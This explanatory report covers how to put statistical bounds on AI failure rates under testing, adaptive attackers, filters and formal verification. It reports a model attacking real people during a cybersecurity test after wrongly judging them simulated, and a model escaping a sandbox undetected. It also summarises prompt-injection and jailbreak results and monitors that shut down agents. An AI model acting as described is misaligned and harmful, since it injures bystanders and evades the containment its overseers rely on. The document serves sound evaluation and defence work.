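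Failures deserve different treatment from passes. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This is also the cautious choice when setting an upper limit on the failure rate, because discarding such failures can only lower the limit.

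If the system's failure rate on real requests is at most g higher in deployment than in a test on the same requests, the testers can add g to their limit. But estimating g requires labelled results from deployment, and showing that g is at most 0.1% would take thousands of them, which is enough to bound the deployment failure rate directly. A developer can do this by releasing the system to a small share of randomly chosen users and checking a random sample of their conversations. This method works for failures such as rude answers or broken code, but it is unsuitable for dangerous ones such as helping someone make a weapon.

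### Changes after testing

Developers often change a model between testing and release. On 23 September, the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) recorded its observations on how well an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 could do AI research. Anthropic released the model 47 days later, on 9 November. METR was judging capability rather than a failure rate, but applying a failure rate from the snapshot to the released model would have required fresh evidence or a record of what had changed.

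A model's safeguards can affect its failure rate as much as its weights do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A low failure rate for Fable on requests in those fields therefore can't be applied to Mythos. AISI's tests have the reverse problem. Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest simulated sandbox undetected in 45% of the runs where it tried, but 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the figure doesn't describe the product that customers use.

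The old bound still holds if a developer adds a filter that only replaces answers with refusals, because this can't raise the rate of harmful answers. Replacing a filter with one that blocks fewer requests could raise it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards equally strong. They could well be if the old filter mostly blocked harmless requests, but the old bound can't establish that.

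If a change affects only requests that the developer can identify in advance, the developer can test those alone. Suppose an update changes only the answers to tax questions, which make up 2% of requests. If 59 randomly drawn tax questions produce no failures, the failure rate on tax questions is at most 5% with 95% confidence, so they add at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If earlier tests bounded the overall rate at 0.1%, also with 95% confidence, the new overall rate is at most 0.2% with 90% confidence, because each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

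Retraining can affect any answer. In general, the developer may as well test the new version from scratch, because comparing it with the old one would take just as many prompts. To show that the old version passes and the new one fails on at most 0.1% of prompts, the developer would have to run both on 2,995 prompts without finding such a case. If the new version alone were tested on 2,995 prompts and passed them all, that would put the same bound on its overall failure rate.

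Frequent updates require many more trials. A developer that retrains every week and wants 95% confidence that all 52 bounds in a year hold has to divide β by 52. Bounding the failure rate at 1% then takes 692 failure-free trials per update, or about 36,000 a year.

Businesses that build on a model also change the system by writing their own standing instructions and connecting it to their own tools, and they may revise both without telling the developer. The developer can include this variation in the test by drawing a random customer's setup along with a random request for each trial, but the resulting limit applies to the average failure rate across customers. One customer in 200 could have a chatbot that fails on every request while the overall failure rate stays below 1%.

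## Attackers who adapt to the system

Attackers choose requests because the system fails on them, which ordinary users don't do, even when they ask for things the testers didn't expect. An attacker sends a prompt, reads the answer and uses it to write the next prompt, so the attempts are not independent and don't come from one fixed distribution.

Suppose a chatbot always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. A tester who sends 1,000 random prompts will see about ten failures. An attacker who sends random prompts until one works, and then keeps reusing it, will see about 900. The Clopper-Pearson formula would then give a failure rate of around 90%, although the chatbot fails on only 1% of random prompts. Testers can also underestimate the failure rate. If they spend 1,000 attempts on slight variations of one hopeless idea, they will see no failures, but this doesn't support the usual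 upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that testers can't estimate average performance from cases they picked because they looked difficult.

### The average and the worst case

Random trials estimate the average failure rate p, which is the sum of r(x)T(x) over all inputs, where r(x) is again the probability of failure on input x and T(x) is the probability of x in the test distribution. An attacker instead looks for an input with a high r(x), ideally the highest. No single term can exceed the sum, so r(x) is at most p/T(x). If p is 0.1%, the system fails at most 10% of the time on a prompt that makes up 1% of the test distribution. But it could fail every time on a prompt that makes up less than 0.1% of the distribution, and nearly every individual prompt is rarer than that.

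Finding such a prompt takes time, and few attackers have unlimited time. For most decisions, the useful quantity is the probability that an attacker with a given budget gets at least one harmful answer. This probability lies between the average and the maximum.

### Trying again

The simplest attacker keeps trying without learning from earlier attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, as with repeated responses to one prompt. At p = 0.1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 1%, p must be about 0.001%, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 298,000 trials with no failures.

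If an attacker only repeats attempts, the formula gives the highest chance of success for a given average p. The true chance is lower if some targets resist much better than others, because extra attempts on a weak target add little. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes an example involving prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. According to VentureBeat, when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

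Attackers who learn from the system's answers can succeed more often than the formula predicts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success rates. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

### Counting whole campaigns

Testers can still use the ordinary bounds if they count each campaign as one trial. A campaign is everything one attacker does within a fixed budget, and it fails or succeeds as a whole. The attempts within a campaign can depend on one another in any way, but the bounds require the campaigns to be independent and come from the same source.

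According to Kaur, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one trial. To run a second, the testers have to start again with a different person or random seed and carry nothing over. Kaur thinks the most likely way to misuse these statistics in the evaluator's favour is to count each prompt as a trial. Thirty failed campaigns of 100 prompts each would then count as 3,000 clean trials, which gives a limit of 0.1%. The correct limit, from 30 trials, is 9.5% per campaign.

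| Campaigns, none successful | Upper limit on success per campaign, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If each campaign has 1,000 attempts, establishing the 1% limit takes 299,000 attempts, about as many as the 298,000 independent trials in the earlier calculation. But this limit also covers attackers who learn during their 1,000 attempts.

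Campaigns by the same person are likely to succeed or fail together, like prompts from one template. If five people run six campaigns each and each person's results are perfectly correlated, the testers have five trials rather than 30, and the limit is 45%. The limit also applies only to a single attacker's chance of success. If ten independent attackers each have a 9.5% chance, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and that attacker may tell the others how.

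The 9.5% applies to attackers with the same skills, tools, access and budget as those in the sample. Some published results state the budget. The Decoder reports that in a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 5.5% of cases against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. In another test, browser agents running Opus 5 withstood the attacks in all 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were independent draws from some population of attacks, the 95% upper limit would be 2.3%, but only for that population.

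Other testers report the attacker's cost. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four models' safeguards against requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to break each model's safeguards reliably, and the estimates differ more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (a method that works across many harmful requests) for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. This result is more informative than a success rate without a budget, but it isn't a confidence bound. If all the work on one model counts as a single campaign, one failed campaign shows with 95% confidence only that such campaigns succeed at most 95% of the time.

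Red teams may not want independent campaigns, because a team that shares its findings attacks more effectively. They can then make a narrower claim. Let s₁ be the probability that campaign 1 succeeds, s₂ the probability that campaign 2 succeeds given that campaign 1 failed, and so on. The probability that all 30 fail is

(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − s₃₀)

If all these chances were above 9.5%, the product would be below 5%. Thirty failures are therefore good evidence that at least one campaign had a chance of 9.5% or less. They put no limit on the chance of success in campaign 31, whose attackers can start with everything learned in the first 30.

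### Checking that the attackers are any good

Thirty failed campaigns give the same 9.5% limit whether the attackers were experts or beginners. The limit is correct in both cases, but a limit based on beginners' attacks is little evidence of what an expert could do.

Kaur therefore compares two rates. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). Kaur measures the strength of this evidence in bits, where one bit halves or doubles the odds, and calls it the procedure's discrimination:

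κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|

If a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system with probability q₁ = 0.9 and against an acceptable one with probability q₀ = 0.1, one failed campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence, if an unsafe system failed on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%. If q₀ rises to 0.85, five failed campaigns together provide only 2.92 bits, and if both rates are 0.9, a failed campaign provides no evidence. Kaur chose these rates for illustration and did not measure them, but they show why a high attack success rate doesn't by itself make a good test.

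Given enough effort, attackers may break every system, in which case both rates are close to 1. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. But for certain kinds of malicious request, two models released six months apart differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them. How well a campaign distinguishes two systems therefore depends on its effort budget. If experts need about one hour to break one model and 40 hours to break another, ten-hour campaigns will distinguish them, but 100-hour campaigns will usually break both.

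To measure q₁, testers need a positive control, a model they know can produce the harmful output. They run the same kind of campaign against it and count the successes. Kaur notes that AI developers routinely build suitable models but almost never report the resulting rate. q₀ is harder to measure because testers need a system they already know is acceptable. When they can't estimate q₀, they can use an upper limit on it, which gives a lower limit on the discrimination.

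Small control experiments leave q₁ and q₀ very uncertain. Suppose 18 of 20 campaigns succeed against the unsafe control and none of 20 against an acceptable system. With the simple estimates, q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0, each failed campaign against the target divides the odds by ten. But with the 95% lower limit on q₁ (0.72) and the 95% upper limit on q₀ (0.14), each failure divides the odds by only about three.

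A positive control also can't show that the attackers would find a different weakness in the target. If the target behaves better when it suspects a test but the control doesn't, the campaigns are less likely to expose a weakness in the target than q₁ implies.

### Audits that choose their own cases

Counting campaigns takes a lot of testing, and Zhou and colleagues offer an alternative for testers who can run only a few dozen cases. Their auditor may choose each case based on earlier results and stop at any time, but the audit only tests whether a weak spot exists and doesn't estimate an average. In their experiments, a weak spot is any group of inputs that makes up at least 5% of the total and on which the system's accuracy is below a threshold.

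At each step, the auditor names a group, draws a random case from it and bets that the system will get it wrong. If the system has no weak spot, its accuracy is at or above the threshold on every group the auditor can name, so every bet is fair or losing, however cleverly the auditor chooses the groups. An auditor who turns $1 into $20 can therefore claim with 95% confidence that a weak spot exists.

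Zhou and colleagues applied this to a language model that extracts information about patients' lives, such as their housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The model's answers agreed with human annotations 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The accuracy threshold was 83%. One possible bet multiplies the auditor's money by 2.18 after an error and by 0.76 after a correct answer, which is fair at exactly 83% accuracy. Against the 58% category, the auditor's money would reach $20 after about 20 cases on average. The automated auditor had no access to the categories, but it learned from the notes to concentrate on those with low accuracy.

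Passing such an audit is much weaker evidence. Zhou and colleagues give the auditor a budget of m cases in which to find a weak spot, and prove that no valid test can do better than chance at declaring a pass before the budget runs out. Even after that, a pass shows the system is robust only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any weak spot that exists. In their experiments, auditors with poor fixed strategies often passed systems that had a weak spot. The 5% minimum also excludes the rare prompts that matter most for catastrophic misuse.

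### Attackers who wait until the test is over

An attacker with access to a system both before and after release has a simple way to defeat any test, which is to do nothing until the test ends. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates the damage. Suppose a test certifies an unattacked system with probability c. Let p be the system's normal failure rate, and v its failure rate under attack. Over H unmonitored tasks after certification, the waiting attacker causes an average of

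H(v − p)c

extra failures. With 1,000 tasks, v = 50%, p = 0 and c = 95%, that is 475. A stricter statistical test doesn't help unless it also certifies fewer unattacked systems, because everything the testers see during the test is the same with or without the attacker. The test's stated error rate can still be correct, even without independent trials, but it applies only to the period of the test.

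Singh ran 48 tests of an AI agent on simulated banking tasks, all of which ended in certification. Singh then continued each test for four more tasks, once with an attacker and once without. The agent violated a security goal in 96 of 192 attacked tasks and in none of the 191 unattacked tasks with a usable result.

Monitoring after release limits this damage. Singh's monitor also works like a gambler betting that the failure rate is above an agreed level, and it shuts the agent down permanently once the winnings are high enough. In deployments of 24 tasks, it cut the average number of violations from 12.00 to 3.81, even though the attacker knew the rule and could see the current winnings. Much of the reduction came from the agent attempting fewer tasks, 12.21 on average, but the violation rate per attempted task also fell, from 50% to 31%. In 48 runs without an attack, the monitor never shut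 the agent down. This approach suits failures that the developer can detect and tolerate a few times, but it acts too late if the first failure is catastrophic.

### Filters that change the attacks

Developers who monitor attacks usually respond to them, and the attackers respond in turn. Zhu and Han model this loop for a filter that blocks malicious prompts. They write P_x for the distribution of prompts the system receives when filter x is in use. Ordinary scenario theory assumes that the distribution is the same for every design.

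Let φ(x) be the lowest-cost filter that makes mistakes on at most a share ε of prompts from P_x. Zhu and Han look for a filter x* with x* = φ(x*), so that the best response to the prompts it attracts is to leave it unchanged. They call this a performative solution, and their procedure for finding one alternates between sampling and refitting:

1. The developer deploys filter x_t, and the attackers respond to it.
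2. The developer draws a sample of independent prompts from P_{x_t} and labels them as malicious or harmless.
3. The developer fits the lowest-cost filter that classifies every sampled prompt correctly and deploys it as x_{t+1}.
4. The developer repeats the process, with samples that grow slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

If the fitting problem is convex, the scenario theorem bounds the new filter's failure rate in step 3. But the bound is for prompts that people sent while the old filter was in place. Zhu and Han assume that the probability of a mistake changes by at most L for each unit of change in the deployed filter. It follows that the new filter's failure rate in use is at most

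ε + L × (distance between the old and new filters)

The extra term vanishes only if successive filters become more and more alike.

Whether the refits converge depends on a number K. If two deployed filters differ by some distance, their ideal replacements differ by at most K times that distance. Suppose the first refit changes the filter by 10 units. With K = 0.5, the next two changes are at most 5 and 2.5 units, and the total can't exceed 20. With K = 1.2, the next two could be 12 and 14.4 units, and the changes could keep growing. Zhu and Han prove convergence for K below 1. K rises with L, so keeping it below 1 requires attackers to respond weakly to changes in the filter. The proof also requires a strongly convex cost and constraints that leave some slack.

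The proof also relies on the doubtful assumption that the fitted filter approaches φ(x) as the sample grows. The filter φ(x) may get a share ε of prompts wrong, but the fitted filter has to get every sampled prompt right. Larger samples therefore push the fitted filter towards making no mistakes, which generally leads to a different filter from φ(x).

Zhu and Han illustrate the method with a simulated linear filter and simulated attackers. In their plots, the malicious prompts shift after the first filter appears, and then both the prompts and the filter's weights settle within a few rounds. They report no error rates.

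The formula for those attackers seems to have the wrong sign. Malicious prompts have the label y = −1 and harmless ones y = +1, and the filter with weights w classifies a prompt ξ correctly when y(w·ξ) is positive. An attacker who wants to evade the filter should make this quantity smaller. In the printed formula, the attacker maximizes this quantity minus a penalty for altering the prompt, so the rewritten prompts become easier to block. If the simulation used this formula, its convergence isn't evidence about attackers who try to get through. With the sign corrected, a filter can work only if malicious prompts start farther from its boundary than the penalty allows attackers to move them. Otherwise, no filter meets the target and the loop has nothing to converge to.

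Real attackers also fit the other assumptions poorly. A small change to a filter can open a gap that someone finds and shares, and the distribution of attacks then changes abruptly. Attackers remember what worked, so redeploying last month's filter wouldn't bring back last month's prompts. The developer needs a random, correctly labelled sample of attacks, but unnoticed attacks are the hardest to include. The model seems more realistic for high-volume automated abuse, such as spam, where attackers put little effort into each message and the developer can collect new examples every day. Even there, the developer would have to measure how strongly attackers respond to changes in the filter before relying on convergence.

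### Guarantees for every input in a region

Formal verification doesn't require a model of the attacker, because it proves that a property holds for every input in a specified region. Such proofs are currently too imprecise to be useful for a whole language model. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) instead verify only the last step of a guardrail classifier, a model that scores prompts for harmfulness and blocks those above a threshold.

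Like a linear filter, that step takes a weighted sum of the list of numbers that represents the prompt. It then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Kezins and colleagues took the lists for 10,000 known toxic prompts and drew a box around them, with a lower limit l_i and an upper limit u_i for each number. The smallest total anywhere in the box is

Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b

where w_i are the weights and b is a constant. A higher total always gives a higher score, so if this worst point is above the threshold, the classifier blocks everything in the box. The calculation is exact and takes one pass through the weights.

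Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Every box they tried contained a point that the classifier would let through, including when they used several smaller boxes. Such a point need not correspond to any real prompt, and they can't convert it back into text. But they also found real failures, as some of the known toxic prompts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. A single box around all the prompts was therefore certain to contain a failure, which they could have found by running the classifier on the 10,000 prompts.

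A successful proof would also have left many toxic prompts uncovered. For Llama, a single box built from 9,900 toxic prompts contained only 23 of 100 new ones.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the toxic prompts and calculated what share of each distribution the classifier would block. They used a balanced threshold, which trades off missed attacks against false alarms, and a strict one, equal to the lowest score among 100 toxic test prompts. For Llama, the two thresholds are the same.

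| Classifier | Share of cloud blocked, balanced | Share of cloud blocked, strict | Toxic test prompts blocked, balanced | Harmless test prompts blocked, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% | 85 of 100 | 83 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 80% | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| BERT | 55% | 100% | 86 of 100 | 59 of 100 |

These shares are averages over a fitted distribution, so they don't protect against an attacker who searches that distribution for prompts that get through. They also depend on how well the distribution fits. The strict threshold is a single number fitted to 100 toxic prompts. If those prompts were random draws, the scenario theorem implies with 95% confidence that at most 3% of similar prompts get through. The distribution fitted for Llama gives 20%. Here the simple count seems more trustworthy than the "certificate". The strict threshold that gives BERT its 100%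 also blocks more than half of the harmless prompts. All the results are for toxicity, and prompts unlike the known examples fall outside the verified regions.

Conversations are harder to cover, because each turn gives the attacker another chance. If a model stays safe with probability at least p̲ on every turn, whatever the attacker does, it stays safe for k turns with probability at least p̲^k. With p̲ = 95%, the guarantee is 60% for 10 turns and 8% for 50. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by sorting conversations into clusters and bounding the risk separately for turns that stay within a cluster and turns that move to another. In one example, the simple formula guarantees a 12% probability of staying safe for 20 turns. If the model stays safe with probability 98% on each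 of 17 turns within a cluster and 70% on each of three moves between clusters, the guarantee rises to 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or 24%.

Liu and colleagues' region consists of all messages within five character edits of a reference message. For GPT-4o, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is at least 55% over five turns and 32% over ten. The model stayed safe in 78% of five-turn tests and 62% of ten-turn tests against a stronger attack that gradually escalates its requests, so the guarantees held but were loose. Liu and colleagues estimate some of the probabilities in their formula from samples, and a sample of edits can miss the most damaging one. Their formal guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the whole request, so evidence about those attackers still has to come from campaigns.

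## When a failure is too rare for any feasible test

A failure rate that looks tiny in a test can produce many failures in use. If a chatbot completes 2,995 trials without a failure, the test supports an upper limit of 0.1% on its failure rate. At that rate, a chatbot that receives a million requests a day will fail on about 1,000 of them.

If n trials produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3N/n on the expected number of failures in N later requests, provided that those requests resemble the test. A bound of one failure therefore takes three clean trials for every later request, so a service with a billion requests a day would need about three billion clean trials to support a bound of one failure a day. That many short prompts would cost $3 million at a tenth of a cent each, which a large developer could afford, but the same number of long agent sessions would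 cost $15 billion at $5 each. The developer would also need three billion independent prompts and a judge that hardly ever misses a failure.

### How far a clean batch can move the odds

Kaur weighs a clean batch of prompts in the same way as a failed attack campaign. If an unsafe system has an elevated failure rate p_u and an acceptable one has a lower rate p_s, each pass multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s). A clean batch of n trials therefore multiplies them by

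[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

For the 520 requests in AdvBench, with p_u = 0.1% and p_s = 0.05%, this ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely before the test would still assign a 44% chance that the system is unsafe after seeing no failures.

When both rates are small, the ratio is close to e^(−n(p_u − p_s)). To multiply the odds by a chosen factor τ, such as one half, the testers need about

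n ≈ ln(1/τ)/(p_u − p_s)

Kaur's exact figures for an acceptable rate of half the elevated one are:

| Elevated rate | Clean trials to halve the odds | To divide them by 10 | To divide them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. With at most 100,000 trials, a batch with no failures can halve the odds only if the failure rate p_u is at least ln 2/(100,000 × 0.5), or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is about one failure in 72,000 trials. At much lower rates, even a batch with no failures barely changes the odds.

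The boundary depends mainly on the number of trials. Even if the acceptable system never failed, the boundary would fall only to about 7 × 10⁻⁶, whereas running a thousand times as many trials would make it a thousand times lower. Relabelling or combining the same results doesn't change what can be detected. Testers can lower the boundary by using a judge that also flags borderline answers, because it counts a more common event, but they then need to know how often unsafe and acceptable systems give such answers. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary, since nobody has measured most of these rates.

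### A clean batch compared with one failure

If exactly one of the n trials fails, the odds that the system is unsafe change by a factor of

(p_u/p_s) × [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^(n − 1)

The failure counts against the system and the n − 1 passes count in its favour. For 520 trials, again with the acceptable rate at half the elevated one, the odds change as follows:

| Elevated rate | No failures | One failure |
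|---|---|---|
| 1% | × 0.07 | × 0.15 |
| 0.2% | × 0.59 | × 1.19 |
| 0.1% | × 0.77 | × 1.54 |
| 0.01% | × 0.97 | × 1.95 |

When failures are rare, a batch with no failures provides almost no evidence that the system is acceptable, while one failure nearly doubles the odds that it is unsafe. One failure can't more than double those odds, because an unsafe system fails only twice as often as an acceptable one. The two results are equally strong evidence when the unsafe system's failure rate is about 0.13%, and above that rate the batch with no failures is stronger evidence.

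Kaur emphasises that at an elevated rate of 1%, a clean batch provides 1.4 times as much evidence, measured in bits, as a single failure. But at that rate both results favour the system, because an unsafe system would fail about five times in 520 trials. A single failure counts against the system only if the elevated rate is below 0.27%. It both counts against the system and provides less evidence than a clean batch only when the elevated rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%, a much narrower range than Kaur's comparison suggests. Both thresholds fall as the batch grows.

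### How much evidence is enough

The evidence required depends on the cost of each mistake. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of delaying an acceptable one. Releasing has the lower expected cost if the odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1/L. If those odds were O before the test, a clean batch has to multiply them by

τ = 1/(L × O)

or less. Kaur's example is a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as costly as a delay and starts with even odds. This regulator needs τ = 0.01, which takes 915 clean trials for an elevated rate of 1% and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%.

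Raising L from 100 to 10,000 only doubles these numbers, because they are proportional to the logarithm of L. Making the failure 100 times rarer multiplies them by 100. The prior odds can also decide the outcome before anyone runs a trial, since a regulator who already put them at 1 to 100 would need no test.

### Software for aircraft

Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. At a constant failure rate, a system that just meets this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

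The requirement was not absurdly strict. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, which raises the overall chance of a failure.

One proposed shortcut was to fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Testing finds the frequent bugs first, so the remaining ones take longer to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some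 large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for every version. Joint failures can also be too rare to test for directly. If versions fail together once in ten million hours, 100 years of testing will probably not reveal it.

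When AI developers combine a model, a filter and a monitor, an attack disguised well enough to pass the filter may also get past the monitor. So even if each misses only one attack in 1,000, the developers can't conclude that only one in a billion gets past all three.

Flight software is an especially hard case because it handles many inputs every second and usually can't run much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day, which testers could check in a tenth of a second, would take only 1.3 years to test to the same standard. Developers can also test many copies of a chatbot at once. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier paper and wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the judge mattered more. They also denied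 having set a universal numerical limit, because what testers can show depends on the system, the evidence and the money available.

### Test miles for self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) repeated the calculation for cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier than human drivers, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

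Showing an improvement over human drivers takes far longer. If the cars were truly 20% safer, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that they were safer, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't use test-driving alone to establish safety, as measured by deaths, before release.

Testing for less serious events takes fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock's zero-failure calculation requires 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study covering about 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless taxis and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate implies about 64 crashes, enough to measure it fairly well. Over the same distance, human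 drivers at the 2013 average rate would cause about 0.5 deaths, so even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence about Waymo's death rate.

Waymo has since driven much further. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports the company's claim that it has driven 271 million driverless miles with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Even without a death, that record would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. Waymo also drove these miles in a service already in use, while Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could show before release.

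### Adding evidence about the design

Testers usually know more about a system than its test results. They may have checked its design, verified some of its parts or used a similar system for years. Bayesian methods can combine this evidence with a test that found no failures, but when failures are rare, the resulting estimate depends mostly on the prior.

Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if an observer starts with a flat prior and sees a system run for t hours without failing, the observer should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. So without strong prior evidence, the observer would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving the system an even chance of surviving a billion more.

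They then ask what an observer would have to believe beforehand to give a system an even chance of surviving a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing. In one example, the observer already gave it a 45.8% chance before the test, which raised that to 50%. A team's record of good projects also helps less than one might hope. Starting from ignorance about a development method, ten successes in ten projects imply a probability of 11/12 that the next will succeed, which leaves considerable doubt about a system that must almost never fail.

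A full prior also has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and few testers can justify so much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs that testers can defend, then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least confidence in the claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as testers specify more of the prior.

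Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied this to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Their developer aims for a death rate g that is 100 times lower than the human rate, and has prior confidence θ that the car meets this goal. The developer wants to claim that the rate is at most ε, the human rate. For a test without deaths, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at g and the remaining 1 − θ just above ε, where an unsafe car is hardest to tell from one that meets the claim. After n miles without a death, the odds that the claim is true are

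[θ/(1 − θ)] × [(1 − g)/(1 − ε)]^n

This is Kaur's ratio turned upside down and multiplied by the prior odds. Reaching 95% confidence means reaching odds of 19 to 1:

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from the formula. The saving at 90% is large because the developer starts at odds of 9 to 1 and needs the road test only to roughly double them. At 50%, the answer is nearly the same as Kalra and Paddock's.

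The argument therefore depends on whether anyone can justify 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest a separate safety system to stop the car, one that uses no machine learning and is simple enough for conventional verification. They acknowledge that how to justify strong enough prior beliefs for cars is still unsolved. Developers of a general chatbot have even less to rely on, because no comparable method can verify the whole model. They may have better evidence about a simple component outside the model, such as a rule that blocks an agent's access to the internet.

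A single death raises the mileage required by the conservative argument from 69 million to about 1.6 billion, by Zhao and colleagues' formula. They assume that no car can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. After one death, the worst prior is the one that puts the 90% at that lowest rate instead of at the goal, even though a death at that rate would be extremely unlikely. The mileage required by the ordinary confidence bound rises only from 275 million to about 435 million.

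The calculation also assumes that miles are independent and that the car does not change. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop the independence assumption and find that, with weak prior evidence, more failure-free runs can eventually lower conservative confidence. A long clean record could come from a reliable system or from one whose failures occur in clusters that the test happened to miss.

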